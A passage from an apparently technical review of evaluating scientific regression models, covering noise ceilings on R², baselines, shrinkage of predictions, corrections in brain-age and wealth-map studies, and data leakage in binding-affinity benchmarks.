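The 2 is there because both measurements contain noise. The estimate for reaction yields, 5.3 percentage points, comes from 64 reactions that chemists ran twice. For a data set on how compounds divide between oil and water, Crusius and colleagues compared 22 results with values from the literature. Their noise estimate was 0.34 log units, but it would have been 0.16 without six compounds outside the range of the test method. A score slightly above the ceiling is therefore a reason to check the noise estimate as well as the model.

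Measuring each test compound several times and averaging the results raises the ceiling on R², but adding more compounds of the same kind doesn't. In the example with a ceiling of 0.75, averaging four measurements per compound cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the ceiling to 0.92. The training data can stay noisy, since a model fitted to many noisy values can average out some of the noise. Crusius and colleagues suggest testing models trained on noisy data on smaller sets of high-quality measurements. They also recommend widening the range of the test data, which raises the ceiling on R² but doesn't lower the smallest achievable RMSE. Widening the range makes sense only if users need predictions over that wider range.

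### Choosing a baseline

Beating the mean is a low bar if scientists already have something better. A more general version of R² replaces the mean with any other predictor:

skill = 1 − MSE of the model / MSE of the baseline

A weak baseline makes a model look good. In the earlier comparison of reaction temperatures, the model with 32 inputs did no better than the mean, but its skill against Tammann's rule was 0.36.

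The corrected band gaps show how much the choice can matter. Carvalho and colleagues report one R² for the final band gap and another for the correction that the network learned. Any error in the correction carries over to the final band gap, so the squared errors are the same and the two R² values differ only in their denominators. The averages that Carvalho and colleagues report also allow an approximate comparison with the uncorrected calculations.

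| Baseline | Share of its squared error that the network removes |
|---|---|
| Mean measured band gap for every material | 0.81 |
| Uncorrected calculation | about 0.58 |
| Calculation plus one average correction | 0.49 |

The 0.81 includes what the physics calculation had already achieved without machine learning. The other two are better measures of the network's contribution, but even 0.49 somewhat overstates it. The data combine results from PBE, which usually gives band gaps that are too small, and HSE06, a more compute-intensive method whose errors nearly cancel on average. A single average correction suits neither method, so a separate average for each would be a harder baseline to beat. The network learned more than these averages, since it also reduced the MAE of HSE06 by 19%.

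Carvalho and colleagues repeated the work with a larger but less reliable set of measurements, and R² for the correction fell from 0.49 to 0.26. They conclude that the quality of the measurements matters more than their number. That may be right, but the test measurements were noisier too, which lowers the highest R² any model could reach. We would therefore expect some drop even from an equally good model.

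Biologists have had a similar argument about models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers turn particular genes up or down. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, five of them pretrained on large collections of single-cell data. In one test, the models were given data on 100 genes altered singly and 62 pairs altered together, and had to predict the effects of altering another 62 pairs. All the models had substantially larger errors than a baseline that added the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale and used no data on pairs.

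Another test used single genes that nobody had altered in the training data. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a baseline that always predicted the average of the training results. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review the code for the test, to reduce the risk that the models had been used badly. They also found that some earlier comparisons may have been too easy. One paper's linear baseline apparently predicted no change for any new gene.

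These models had looked accurate partly because of the range effect. Genes differ greatly in their normal activity, and altering one gene usually leaves most of the others almost unchanged. A prediction that copies the untreated cell will therefore correlate strongly with the result. *The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) measured this for GEARS, one of the seven models, on 509 genes that were not altered in its training data. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.977, but it was only 0.076 for the change from untreated cells. Predicting the average change from the training data for every gene gave 0.267.

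*How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites broader benchmarks that agree with Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, but *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes the negative results largely to the metrics. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had found the same overall result with several metrics, including the correlation of changes. Still, metrics can disagree about which model is better. When Gao retrained GEARS to predict changes, its correlation rose to 0.179, still below the simple average's 0.267, but it got the direction of change right for 68% of genes, compared with 57% for the average. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers the matter open and advises choosing metrics to suit the intended application.

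The baseline should also be whatever people would use without the new model, such as an existing calculation, a rule of thumb or a linear model. Copying the value of the most similar training compound is another useful baseline, especially when the training set contains compounds closely similar to the test compounds.

### How precise an R² is

To work out how uncertain an R² is, Hawinkel and colleagues treat it as a comparison of two estimates, the MSE of the model and that of the mean, and derive its standard error from the uncertainty in both. For a model that is already fitted and n independent test points, their approach leads to a simple approximation:

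standard error ≈ 2(1 − R²) √(R²/n)

This assumes normally distributed values, and errors that are unrelated to the predictions. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way.

| Test points | Interval for an R² of 0.5 | Interval for an R² of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

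With 50 test points, an R² of 0.80 is little evidence that a model is better than one that scored 0.75 on a different test set. If two models predict the same test points, the comparison is usually more precise, because an unusual test set tends to raise or lower both scores together. Authors can estimate the uncertainty in the difference in R² by resampling the test points many times and recalculating the difference each time.

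The approximation underestimates the standard error for cross-validation on small data sets. For the 62 rapeseed plants mentioned earlier, it gives a standard error of 0.10 for the R² of 0.42 on seed number. Hawinkel and colleagues' full method gives 0.20, because it accounts for the same plants being used to fit and test the models. They also predicted the width of one of the leaves, with an R² of 0.72 and an interval from 0.58 to 0.86. The difference between the two scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so they don't establish that leaf width is easier to predict than seed number.

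The approximation is useless when some points lie far from the rest. For the five compounds with an R² of 0.975, it gives a standard error of about 0.02, but removing one compound changes R² to −1.

### The case for R² as the standard metric

In *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE* (2021), Chicco, Warrens and Jurman recommend R² as the standard metric for regression in every scientific field. They argue that an RMSE of 0.7 could come from an excellent model or a poor one, whereas an R² of 0.8 clearly indicates a very good model, whatever the range and distribution of the actual values. They add that R² can be compared across studies that use different scales, such as a depression score from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 10.

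R² has no units, but it is still hard to compare between studies, because they usually differ in the people they study and often in how much the outcome varies. Suppose a model predicts a depression score with an RMSE of 5 points in both the general population, where the standard deviation of the scores is 15, and a clinic, where it is 7. R² is 0.89 in the general population and 0.49 in the clinic, even though the typical error is identical.

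R² depends on the range and distribution of the actual values because their variance is part of the formula, so the claim that these don't matter is wrong. R² can also be high when most predictions are wrong. In the example with values from 1 to 10,000, it was 0.98 even though four of the five predictions were wrong by a factor of ten. This contradicts Chicco and colleagues' further claim that R² is high only if the model predicts most of the values correctly. They do acknowledge the problem with clusters, noting that a good overall R² can hide low R² values in separate parts of the data.

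R² and RMSE work equally well for choosing between models on a single test set. Chicco and colleagues point out that the two always give the same ranking, because the variance of the actual values is the same for every model.

Their best argument is that an RMSE means little to a reader who doesn't know how much the target varies. Authors can solve this by reporting the standard deviation of the test values beside the RMSE, which also lets readers calculate R². The noise level and the error of a sensible baseline are just as useful, and Carvalho and colleagues give both for their band gaps. Where a material had several published measurements, their standard deviation was typically 0.10 eV. The correction roughly halved the MAE of the fast calculations, to 0.47 eV. Readers can therefore tell that the correction is worth having and that measurement noise probably accounts for only a small part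 of the remaining error.

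## What the plot shows about bias

Authors who write that their model has "low bias" may be making any of three claims about its errors:

- The mean error is zero, so there is no overall offset.
- The errors show no trend across predicted values. Compounds with a predicted melting point of 200 °C melt at 200 °C on average, and the same holds for every other prediction.
- The errors show no trend across actual values. Compounds that really melt at 200 °C have an average prediction of 200 °C, and the same holds for every other melting point.

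A good model usually meets the claim about predicted values but not the similar-sounding claim about actual values. An example with six invented compounds shows why.

| Actual | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | −2 |
| 6 | 8 | +2 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | −2 |

The mean error is 0. The compounds predicted at 4 have an average actual value of 4, and those predicted at 8 have an average of 8, so the errors have no trend across predicted values. But the model predicts the lowest value too high and the highest too low. If a compound's inputs only determine which half of the table it belongs to, no model could have a smaller squared error than this one.

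Textbooks use "bias" in a fourth sense, as the counterpart of variance. Suppose researchers train the same kind of model on many different samples and collect each trained model's prediction for one molecule. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the correct value, and variance is how much the predictions differ from each other. A parity plot usually shows predictions from a single trained model, so it can't separate the two.

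### Why good predictions shrink towards the mean

A least-squares fit leaves errors that are uncorrelated with its predictions. If they were correlated, stretching or compressing all the predictions slightly would reduce the squared error, so the fit would not have been the best one. Write each actual value as y = ŷ + e, where e is the part that the model misses. Because ŷ and e are uncorrelated,

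variance of y = variance of ŷ + variance of e

covariance of ŷ and y = variance of ŷ

From the first line, R² is the variance of ŷ divided by the variance of y. The slopes of the two lines that one can fit through a parity plot follow:

slope of predicted on actual = covariance / variance of y = R²

slope of actual on predicted = covariance / variance of ŷ = 1

The average prediction for compounds with actual value y is therefore the mean plus R²(y − mean), and their expected error is

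(R² − 1)(y − mean)

With an R² of 0.81, the model underpredicts a compound 20 units above the mean by an average of 3.8 units (0.19 × 20). In the table of six compounds, R² and the slope of predicted on actual values are both 0.6.

*Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) gives a version of this derivation for linear regression. The slopes are exact for the training data of a linear model with a constant term, and hold approximately for other models and for test data if the predictions are right on average. The formula for the expected error also assumes a straight-line trend. Alexander and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to expect a slope of 1 when predicted values are regressed on actual ones.

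The model predicts very high melting points too low because they are often partly due to something the inputs don't capture. If Marimuthu and McGuire's melting-point predictions are right on average, their R² of 0.86 implies that the model underpredicts a compound melting 150 °C above the mean by about 21 °C.

Shrinkage matters most to people looking for extreme cases. If the values are normally distributed, about 23 compounds in 1,000 lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. A model with an R² of 0.81 predicts that only 13 do, and one with an R² of 0.5 predicts 2. When screening for such compounds, ranking them by predicted value is therefore better than selecting only those predicted to exceed the threshold.

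Other models shrink their predictions too. Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, fitted four common methods to simulated data with 100 training points. On new data from a linear relationship, the slope of predicted on actual was 0.61 for kernel ridge regression, 0.44 for the lasso, 0.32 for XGBoost and 0.25 for a random forest. XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees, had a slope of 0.98 on its training data, so a plot of training points can hide nearly all of the shrinkage.

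### Which variable goes on which axis

Because the two slopes differ, a model can look better or worse depending on which values go on which axis. Piñeiro, Perelman and colleagues (2008), in *How to evaluate models*, found no consensus among ecologists on this choice. They argued that observed values belong on the vertical axis and predictions on the horizontal one, and that it is incorrect to regress predicted on observed values and compare the result with the diagonal.

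Pauwels, Guyot and Walker (2019), in *Evaluating model results in scatter plots*, argued for the opposite. They describe the original experiment, which added random noise with a standard deviation of 15 to the numbers from 1 to 60 and fitted a line to the result. Regressing the noisy values on the fitted ones gave a slope of 1, while the reverse regression gave slopes between about 0.4 and 0.8. They calculate that the reverse slope should average 0.56, which is also the expected R² of the fit.

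Their own example is a poorly calibrated model of four months of flow in the Zwalm, a river in Belgium. The model clearly underestimated the peaks and tended to overestimate low flows. Regressing simulated on observed flow showed this, but regressing observed on simulated flow gave a line very close to the diagonal, which they regard as misleadingly favourable.

Each side is right, because the two slopes answer different questions. A slope of 1 for actual on predicted means that the predictions can be taken at face value on average, and that stretching or compressing them would not reduce the squared error. A model with this slope may still miss a flood. The slope of predicted on actual measures how much of a peak the model reproduces, which is what a flood warning service needs to know. But a value below 1 is not evidence of a mistake in the model, because even the best possible predictions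 from imperfect inputs would have a slope below 1.

The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation, r², so both can equal 1 only if the points lie exactly on a line. Regressing observed values on predicted ones, as Piñeiro and colleagues recommend, is better for judging whether predictions are systematically wrong. The plot can use either layout, as long as the author labels the axes and states which variable was regressed on which.

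### Noisy inputs

One common reason for an R² below 1 is error in the inputs. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, works out the effect for astronomy, where models estimate the properties of stars from noisy measurements of their light. Suppose that y = βx, and that the true inputs have standard deviation σ_range. If each measured input also contains random error with standard deviation σₓ, least squares gives an average slope of λβ instead of β, where

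λ = 1 / [1 + (σₓ/σ_range)²]

The noise spreads the points horizontally without moving them vertically, so the best-fitting line is flatter. The factor λ is 0.99 if the true inputs vary ten times as much as the noise, 0.9 if they vary three times as much, and 0.5 if they vary equally. In this simple case, λ is also the slope of predicted on true values.

More training data doesn't help, because λ doesn't depend on the number of points. Ting also shows that noise in the training answers doesn't cause this flattening when predictions are compared with true values. In a simulation by Lee and Chen, doubling the noise in the outcome did halve the slope, from 0.67 to 0.34, because they compare predictions with outcomes that include the noise. A parity plot normally makes the same comparison, so in the earlier example with an R² ceiling of 0.75, a model that predicts every true value exactly will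 have a slope of 0.75 on the plot.

In a sequel, Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, shows that neural networks have the same problem and proposes a remedy called LatentNN. An ordinary network treats the measured inputs as exact. LatentNN also estimates the true inputs, by adjusting each training input while it adjusts the network's weights. It minimises the sum of two penalties:

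Σ (prediction error)² / σ_y² + Σ (change to the input)² / σₓ²

where σ_y is the noise in the training answers. An input can move far from its measured value only if the measurement is noisy and the move makes the prediction much better. The table gives the slope of predicted on true values in four of the tests.

| Test | Ordinary network | LatentNN |
|---|---|---|
| One input, noise as large as the signal | 0.5 | about 1 |
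| Three related inputs, noise as large as the signal | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Simulated starlight at 3 wavelengths, 10% noise | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Simulated starlight at 10 wavelengths, 10% noise | 0.5 | about 0.95 or higher |

The starlight tests estimate a star's content of elements heavier than helium. With a slope of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale and typical training stars at 10% of the Sun's level, the model would predict about 3% for a star that is actually at 1%. Astronomers could then mistake one of the rarest and oldest kinds of star for a more ordinary one.

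All these tests use simulated data with known noise. In practice, users must estimate the noise levels, and underestimating the input noise leaves some of the shrinkage uncorrected. Ting also tuned LatentNN to bring the slope as close to 1 as possible but tuned the ordinary network for low error, which favours LatentNN in a comparison of slopes.

A slope of 1 does not make individual predictions more accurate either. LatentNN still receives noisy inputs when it makes a prediction. In the test with one input, it learned the true relationship, y = 2x, so it doubles the noise along with the signal. When the noise is as large as the signal, its mean squared error equals the variance of y, and its R² is 0, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary network's flatter line.

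### Whether to correct the shrinkage

Shrinkage becomes a problem when researchers use predictions as data in a later analysis. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, studied maps of wealth in Africa that a neural network produces from satellite images. They used surveys of about 69,000 places in 30 countries, with wealth on a scale from 0 to 100. On held-out places, R² was about 0.75 and the slope of predicted on actual averaged 0.79. If an aid project raised wealth by 10 points, comparing predicted wealth in places with and without the project would give an estimate of about 7.9 points. Adding more places would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias.

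A similar problem affects brain-age research, in which a model predicts people's ages from brain scans and researchers interpret the predicted age minus the actual age as a sign of how fast the brain is ageing. Shrinkage makes this gap too high for young people and too low for old ones. If R² is 0.5 and two equally healthy groups have average ages of 60 and 70, the older group's gap will be 5 years lower, so anything more common in that group will seem to protect the brain. *Current challenges and future directions for brain age prediction in children*, a 2025 review, cites the extreme case in which the scans contain no information about age, so the gap is simply a linear function of age.

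Lee and Chen propose outcome-calibrated regression, which minimises squared error subject to two conditions on the training data: the slope of predicted on actual must be 1, and the mean error must be 0. For a linear model with a constant term, this gives the same predictions as stretching the ordinary ones away from the mean:

corrected prediction = mean + (ŷ − mean) / R²

The stretching also magnifies the errors. With s² for the variance of the actual values, the new mean squared error is

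s²/R² − 2s² + s² = s²(1 − R²)/R² = MSE / R²

The new R² is therefore 2 − 1/R². An R² of 0.9 falls only slightly, to 0.89, but 0.75 falls to 0.67 and 0.5 falls to 0. If the original R² is below 0.5, the corrected predictions are worse than always guessing the mean.

Published results come close to this formula, even where the researchers corrected the slope in a different way.

| Data | Slope before and after | Error or R² before and after | Expected from the formula |
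|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two inputs (Lee and Chen, 2026) | 0.34 to 1 | MSE 0.99 to 3.01 | 2.97 |
| Brain age, UK Biobank (Lee and Chen, 2024) | 0.33 to 0.93 | RMSE 6.1 to 10.8 years | 10.7 years |
| Wealth maps (Pettersson and colleagues) | 0.79 to 0.99 | R² about 0.75 to 0.67–0.70 | 0.67 |

For the brain-age data, using the slope of 0.33 as an estimate of R² in the formula implies that the standard deviation of the ages was about 7.5 years. Guessing the average age for everyone would therefore have been more accurate than the corrected model. The correction did reduce the average overprediction for the youngest quarter from 7.3 years to 1.5, and Lee and Chen consider the higher RMSE "not critical" given that improvement. That is reasonable for comparing groups, where random errors largely cancel out, but not for estimating one patient's brain age.

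Even for comparing groups, the correction assumes that the variable under study is related to the predictions only through the actual outcome. If an aid project builds roads that are visible from space, the model may predict more wealth whether or not anyone is richer, and stretching the predictions would exaggerate that increase. The correction also makes the estimate worse if the variable is one of the inputs to a linear model fitted by least squares. The model's errors are uncorrelated with every input, so the original predictions already give the right coefficient and the stretched ones overstate it by a factor of 1/R².

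Lee and Chen tested their method on a simulated analysis of this kind, where the correct coefficient was 0.5. The ordinary predictions gave estimates near 0. The corrected predictions gave average estimates between 0.26 and 0.66 across eight settings, but with standard deviations from 0.6 to 3.3, so the result of a single study would often be useless. The inputs appear to have been unrelated to the outcome. With two random inputs and 200 people, chance alone gives a training R² of about 0.01, which would shrink a coefficient of 0.5 to 0.005, exactly the average that Lee and Chen report. The corrected predictions could recover the coefficient only because the model had been fitted to the same people's outcomes, and for new people they would contain no information about the outcome.

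Pettersson and colleagues estimate the slope and intercept on held-out data instead, then reverse their effect. In their simulation, this raised the slope of estimated effects on true effects from 0.54 to 1.01. Prediction-powered inference measures the mean error on a fresh sample with known outcomes and subtracts it. On real aid projects with 10% fresh data, its average error was 0.73 points, higher than the 0.69 with no correction, though it fell with more data. The method Pettersson and colleagues prefer, which uses Tweedie's formula, reduced the error to 0.57. It is unclear why the error fell, because the adjustment as printed averages to zero within each group and so should hardly change the difference between groups.

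### Corrections that use the answer

Some brain-age studies fit a line to predicted against actual age, then replace each prediction with the actual age plus the prediction's distance from that line. This correction legitimately removes the age trend from the gap between predicted and actual age, but the result is no longer a prediction because it uses the actual age. If a model guesses 50 for everyone, its predictions all lie exactly on the fitted line, so the "corrected" predictions equal the actual ages and have an R² of 1.

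For predictions that are right on average, this correction changes R² to 1 − R²(1 − R²), which is never below 0.75. *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* (2026) reports that R² rose from 0.76 to 0.81 for 179 young people, close to the 0.82 that the formula gives. *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs* cites a proof by Butler and colleagues that predictions corrected in this way have a correlation of at least about 0.87 with actual age, even if the scans are unrelated to age.

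*Deviation in development of dorsal association tracts during preadolescence* (2026) corrects the gap but avoids the problem by reporting accuracy only for the uncorrected predictions. Researchers can also leave the gap uncorrected and include actual age as a variable in the later analysis.

*Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms* (2026) uses a correction that doesn't need the person's actual age. It subtracts the fitted line's intercept from the prediction and divides the result by the line's slope. The line should come from validation or cross-validated predictions, because a flexible model may show almost no shrinkage on the data it was fitted to.

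### Checks for systematic error

The most useful plot for finding systematic errors has the errors on the vertical axis and the predictions on the horizontal axis. If the predictions are right on average, the points scatter evenly around zero across the whole plot. A tilt means the predictions are too spread out or too bunched, and a curve, such as the one behind an S-shaped parity plot, means a straight-line correction won't be enough. The *regression case* guide to metrica, a software package for assessing models, plots the errors against the observed values instead. On that plot, even an ideal model shows a trend, with a slope of 1 − R² if the error is actual minus predicted.

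Authors should also report the slope of actual on predicted for the test set, with its uncertainty. For n independent test points and predictions that are right on average, its standard error is roughly

√[(1 − R²) / (nR²)]

With 50 points and an R² of 0.81, the slope's standard error is about 0.07, so any slope between 0.86 and 1.14 is compatible with 1. A slope clearly above 1 means the predictions are too close together. In the five-point example at the start, where R² was 0.95, the slope of actual on predicted was 1.23. Stretching those predictions by that factor would raise R² to 0.98. This kind of correction reduces the squared error, unlike one that forces the slope of predicted on actual to 1.

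Systematic errors in different subgroups can cancel in the overall slope and mean error. A model that predicts alcohols 15 °C too high and an equal number of acids 15 °C too low has a mean error of zero. Authors should therefore give the mean error for each important subgroup and for several ranges of the predicted value. The standard error of each mean is the standard deviation of the errors in that group divided by the square root of the number of compounds. If the errors have a standard deviation of 36 °C, a subgroup of 25 compounds has a standard error of about 7 °C, so a mean error of 10 °C could easily be due to chance. Among 20 subgroups, about one will have a mean error outside its 95% range even if the model has no systematic errors.

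The mean error for the highest and lowest quarters of the actual values will rarely be zero. It is also worth reporting, as Lee and Chen do, because it shows how far off the model tends to be for the extreme cases users may care about most.

A model that passes all these checks on a random test set can still have large systematic errors on other sets of cases, even ones drawn from the same population. If a chemist picks compounds from that population because their measured values are 20 units above the mean, a model with an R² of 0.81 will underpredict them by 3.8 units on average. New kinds of compound can add their own offsets, as happens with chemical elements that were missing from the training data.

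A change in the quality of the inputs can do more damage. Suppose a model learns an exact linear relationship from clean measurements, and a laboratory then uses it with an instrument whose noise is as large as the signal. The slope of actual on predicted falls from 1 to 0.5, and R² falls from 1 to 0, although the compounds and the model are the same. Ting notes that the features in starlight vary about ten times less in LAMOST, a low-resolution survey, than in the high-resolution survey APOGEE. The same percentage of noise therefore causes much more shrinkage in LAMOST, so a slope measured on one survey can't be assumed to hold for the other.

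## Whether the test points are independent of the training data

The checks described so far assume that the test set gives a fair estimate of the model's error on new cases. It doesn't if the model receives information about the test answers that it wouldn't have in real use, which is called leakage. For example, a test compound may also be in the training set under another name. Its point will probably lie close to the diagonal, and the parity plot doesn't show that the answer was in the training data.

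### How test answers reach the model

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, divide leakage into eight types. Many of their examples involve predicting categories, but every type can also occur in regression.

| Type of leakage | Example in regression |
|---|---|
| No test set | The parity plot shows the compounds used for training. |
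| Preprocessing before the split | A researcher fills gaps in the data with estimates based on all the compounds, including the test compounds. |
| Feature selection before the split | A researcher keeps the inputs that correlate best with melting point across all the compounds. |
| Duplicates | The same compound is in the database under two names, one in the training set and one in the test set. |
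| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts patients' blood pressure from records that include their dose of a blood pressure drug. |
| Temporal leakage | A model predicts a river's flow on 10 May after training on data from 11 May. |
| Non-independence | Several hardness readings from one steel bar fall on both sides of the split. |
| Sampling bias | A researcher leaves out the compounds that are hardest to predict, then claims the same accuracy for all compounds. |

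Scaling the inputs with the mean of all the data, instead of the mean of the training data, usually changes the score very little, but selecting features using all the data can raise it much more. Suppose that 100 compounds each come with 10,000 random numbers as inputs, and a researcher keeps the ten inputs that correlate best with melting point across all 100 compounds. A linear regression on those ten inputs will have a cross-validated R² of about 0.5, although they have nothing to do with melting point. If the researcher repeats the selection in each fold, using only that fold's training compounds, R² falls below 0.

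A random split usually separates repeated measurements of the same object. If a data set has five hardness readings for each steel bar and a random fifth of all readings go into the test set, 99.8% of the test readings will have at least one reading from the same bar in the training set. A flexible model can identify the bar from its composition and return the hardness recorded for that bar in the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this is leakage only if the claim is about new bars. The test is fair if the goal is to predict further readings from the same bars.

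Whether an input is legitimate also depends on how the model will be used. The dose of a blood pressure drug reveals much of the answer, so it isn't a legitimate input for a model meant to find people with undiagnosed high blood pressure, who aren't taking the drug. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore don't divide this type of leakage any further, and ask researchers to justify each input from their knowledge of the field.

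Sampling bias doesn't reveal test answers to the model, but Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also produces a score that is too high for the claim. Sampling bias could affect the melting-point models described earlier, since Marimuthu and McGuire's automatic filter removed 1,309 of the 7,476 compounds. If these were mostly erroneous entries, removing them made the test fairer. If many were correct but unusual, the remaining compounds' melting points are easier to predict than those of organic compounds in general.

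Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that Kapoor and Narayanan last updated in May 2024, covers 41 reviews that found leakage in 648 papers from 30 fields. Their 2023 article had counted 294 papers in 17 fields. They suggest in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that even the higher figure is a vast underestimate, because systematic searches often find leakage in most of the papers sampled. The total doesn't measure how common leakage is or how much each paper's score would change without it, and 156 of the 648 papers come from a single review of legal research.

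Leakage can change results enough to overturn a conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers in which complex models appeared to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, an older statistical method. After they corrected the leaks, the complex models were no longer substantially better in any of the four. They say nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, so a reader who wants to rule out leakage may need the code and the data.

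### A benchmark with close matches in the training data

Drug designers want to predict how strongly a small molecule, or ligand, will bind to a protein. They express this strength, the binding affinity, as pK, a logarithmic scale on which one unit is a factor of ten. The largest source of training data is PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 protein–ligand complexes with known three-dimensional structures and measured affinities. Researchers commonly test their models on CASF-2016, a benchmark of 285 complexes, which they leave out of the training data. But the training data can still contain complexes almost identical to those in the benchmark.

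Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) found in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* that 49% of the benchmark complexes had a match in the training data. A training complex counted as a match if its protein's shape, its ligand's chemical structure and the ligand's position in the protein were similar to those of the benchmark complex, and its affinity was within one pK unit.

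They then measured how well affinity could be predicted just by looking up similar complexes. For each benchmark complex, they averaged the affinities of the five most similar training complexes. These averages had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values and an RMSE of 1.517, which is competitive with some published deep-learning models. Comparing only the ligands worked almost as well.

To reduce the leakage, Graber and colleagues removed 711 training complexes that matched a benchmark complex or had a nearly identical ligand with a similar affinity. They removed another 1,451 for closely resembling other training complexes. With the remaining data, which they call PDBbind CleanSplit, the correlation for the five-complex average fell to 0.653 and its RMSE rose to 1.648.

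They also tried to retrain the leading published models but succeeded only with Pafnucy and GenScore, because the others lacked public code, training instructions or public training data. The table gives RMSE on the benchmark for Pafnucy, GEMS (Graber and colleagues' own neural network) and the lookups.

| Predictor | Trained on all the data | Trained on the filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
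| Average of the five with the most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without information about the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

When trained on all the data, Pafnucy had the lowest error of any model tested on the complete benchmark. Filtering the training data raised its error by 42%, which left it only slightly better than looking up five similar complexes in the unfiltered data.

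GenScore lost much less accuracy, ending with a correlation of 0.780 and an RMSE of 1.362. That RMSE slightly overstates GenScore's accuracy, because the benchmark's software converts its output to pK units with a line fitted to the measured affinities in the test set. After such a fit, RMSE equals s√(1 − r²), where s is the standard deviation of the affinities, so s is about 2.2. The lookup of similar complexes therefore had an R² of about 0.51 before filtering and 0.43 after it.

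GEMS held up best. Graber and colleagues also report its error on the 144 benchmark complexes that had no match in the training data, so its approximate error on the other 141 can be calculated.

| Training data for GEMS | RMSE on complexes with a match | RMSE on complexes without a match |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | about 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Filtered data | about 1.24 | 1.37 |

Before filtering, GEMS was far more accurate on complexes with a match, so its overall RMSE of 1.223 greatly understated its error on new kinds of complex. After filtering, the two groups had similar errors, and GEMS improved on complexes without a match despite having less training data. Graber and colleagues suggest that near-copies within the training data had led the model to memorise them. That is plausible, but with only 144 complexes, chance could account for part of the improvement.

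The final GEMS scores may still be slightly optimistic. An early version did much worse on the filtered data, and its performance recovered only after Graber and colleagues changed the architecture substantially. They chose the final model by cross-validation, but knowing how earlier versions had scored on the benchmark may have influenced the design. Affinity data deposited after 2020 would be a stricter test.

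The filter also leaves some close relatives of the benchmark complexes in the training data, because it removes them only if their affinities are similar. Suppose a benchmark complex has a pK of 8, and three nearly identical training complexes with different ligands have values of 7.5, 8.3 and 5. The filter removes the first two and keeps the third, so a lookup now finds only the misleading value. Part of the fall in the lookup's accuracy may therefore come from using the test affinities to choose which complexes to remove. Graber and colleagues deliberately kept such complexes as examples of small structural changes that greatly affect affinity, but their description of the two sets as "strictly separated" overstates the separation.

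### When leakage changes which model looks best

Leakage can mislead a choice between models if it raises some scores more than others. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HonestAffinity*, found that it may do so. They trained several versions of an affinity model on 11,513 PDBbind complexes. One version represented each protein with the output of ESM-2, a large neural network trained on protein sequences. Another learned its own representation of each amino acid from the affinity data.

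They tested both on CASF-2016 and on three test sets from which another group had removed complexes too similar to the training data. Of the 285 complexes in CASF-2016, 124 were also in the training data. The table gives Pearson's correlation, averaged over three training runs.

| Data | With ESM-2 | Without ESM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 0.548 | 0.529 |
| CASF-2016 | 0.747 | 0.713 |
| Leak-free test set, loosest limit | 0.507 | 0.531 |
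| Leak-free test set, stricter limit | 0.496 | 0.538 |
| Leak-free test set, strictest limit | 0.433 | 0.497 |

A researcher who relied on the validation set or CASF-2016 would choose the version with ESM-2, which did worse on all three leak-free sets. When Wei and colleagues resampled the test complexes, the version without ESM-2 still did better on each leak-free set. The advantage of ESM-2 on those first two datasets is less certain, because it is about as large as the variation between training runs.

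Wei and colleagues suggest that ESM-2 mainly helps the model recognise protein families, which is useful only if the training data include the family. Graber and colleagues found almost the opposite with GEMS. Adding inputs from language models, including ESM-2, improved its benchmark score when they trained it on the filtered data, but not on all the data. The models and filters differ in many ways, so neither result is a safe guide for a new model. Both groups could detect the effect only because they tested with and without leakage.

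### Shortcuts that remain without duplicates

A model can score well for the wrong reason even if no test case has a near-duplicate in the training data. Research groups specialise, so a material's composition can indicate which group probably made it, and some groups consistently make better materials than others. A model that relies on this shortcut can predict well within the data set but may fail elsewhere.

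In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) tested for shortcuts in five tasks with data from published papers. In each task, one model predicted a material's authors, journal and year of publication from its chemical description. A second model then predicted the material's properties from those predictions alone. Jablonka compared its results with those of an ordinary model that used the chemical description directly.

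Predictions based on the guessed authors, journals and years were no better than always predicting the mean for the capacity of battery materials. For the colour of light emitted by molecules used in displays, their error was between those of the ordinary model and the mean. They were 65.5% accurate on whether a metal–organic framework, a kind of porous crystal, survives the removal of solvent, which is better than chance but worse than the ordinary model.

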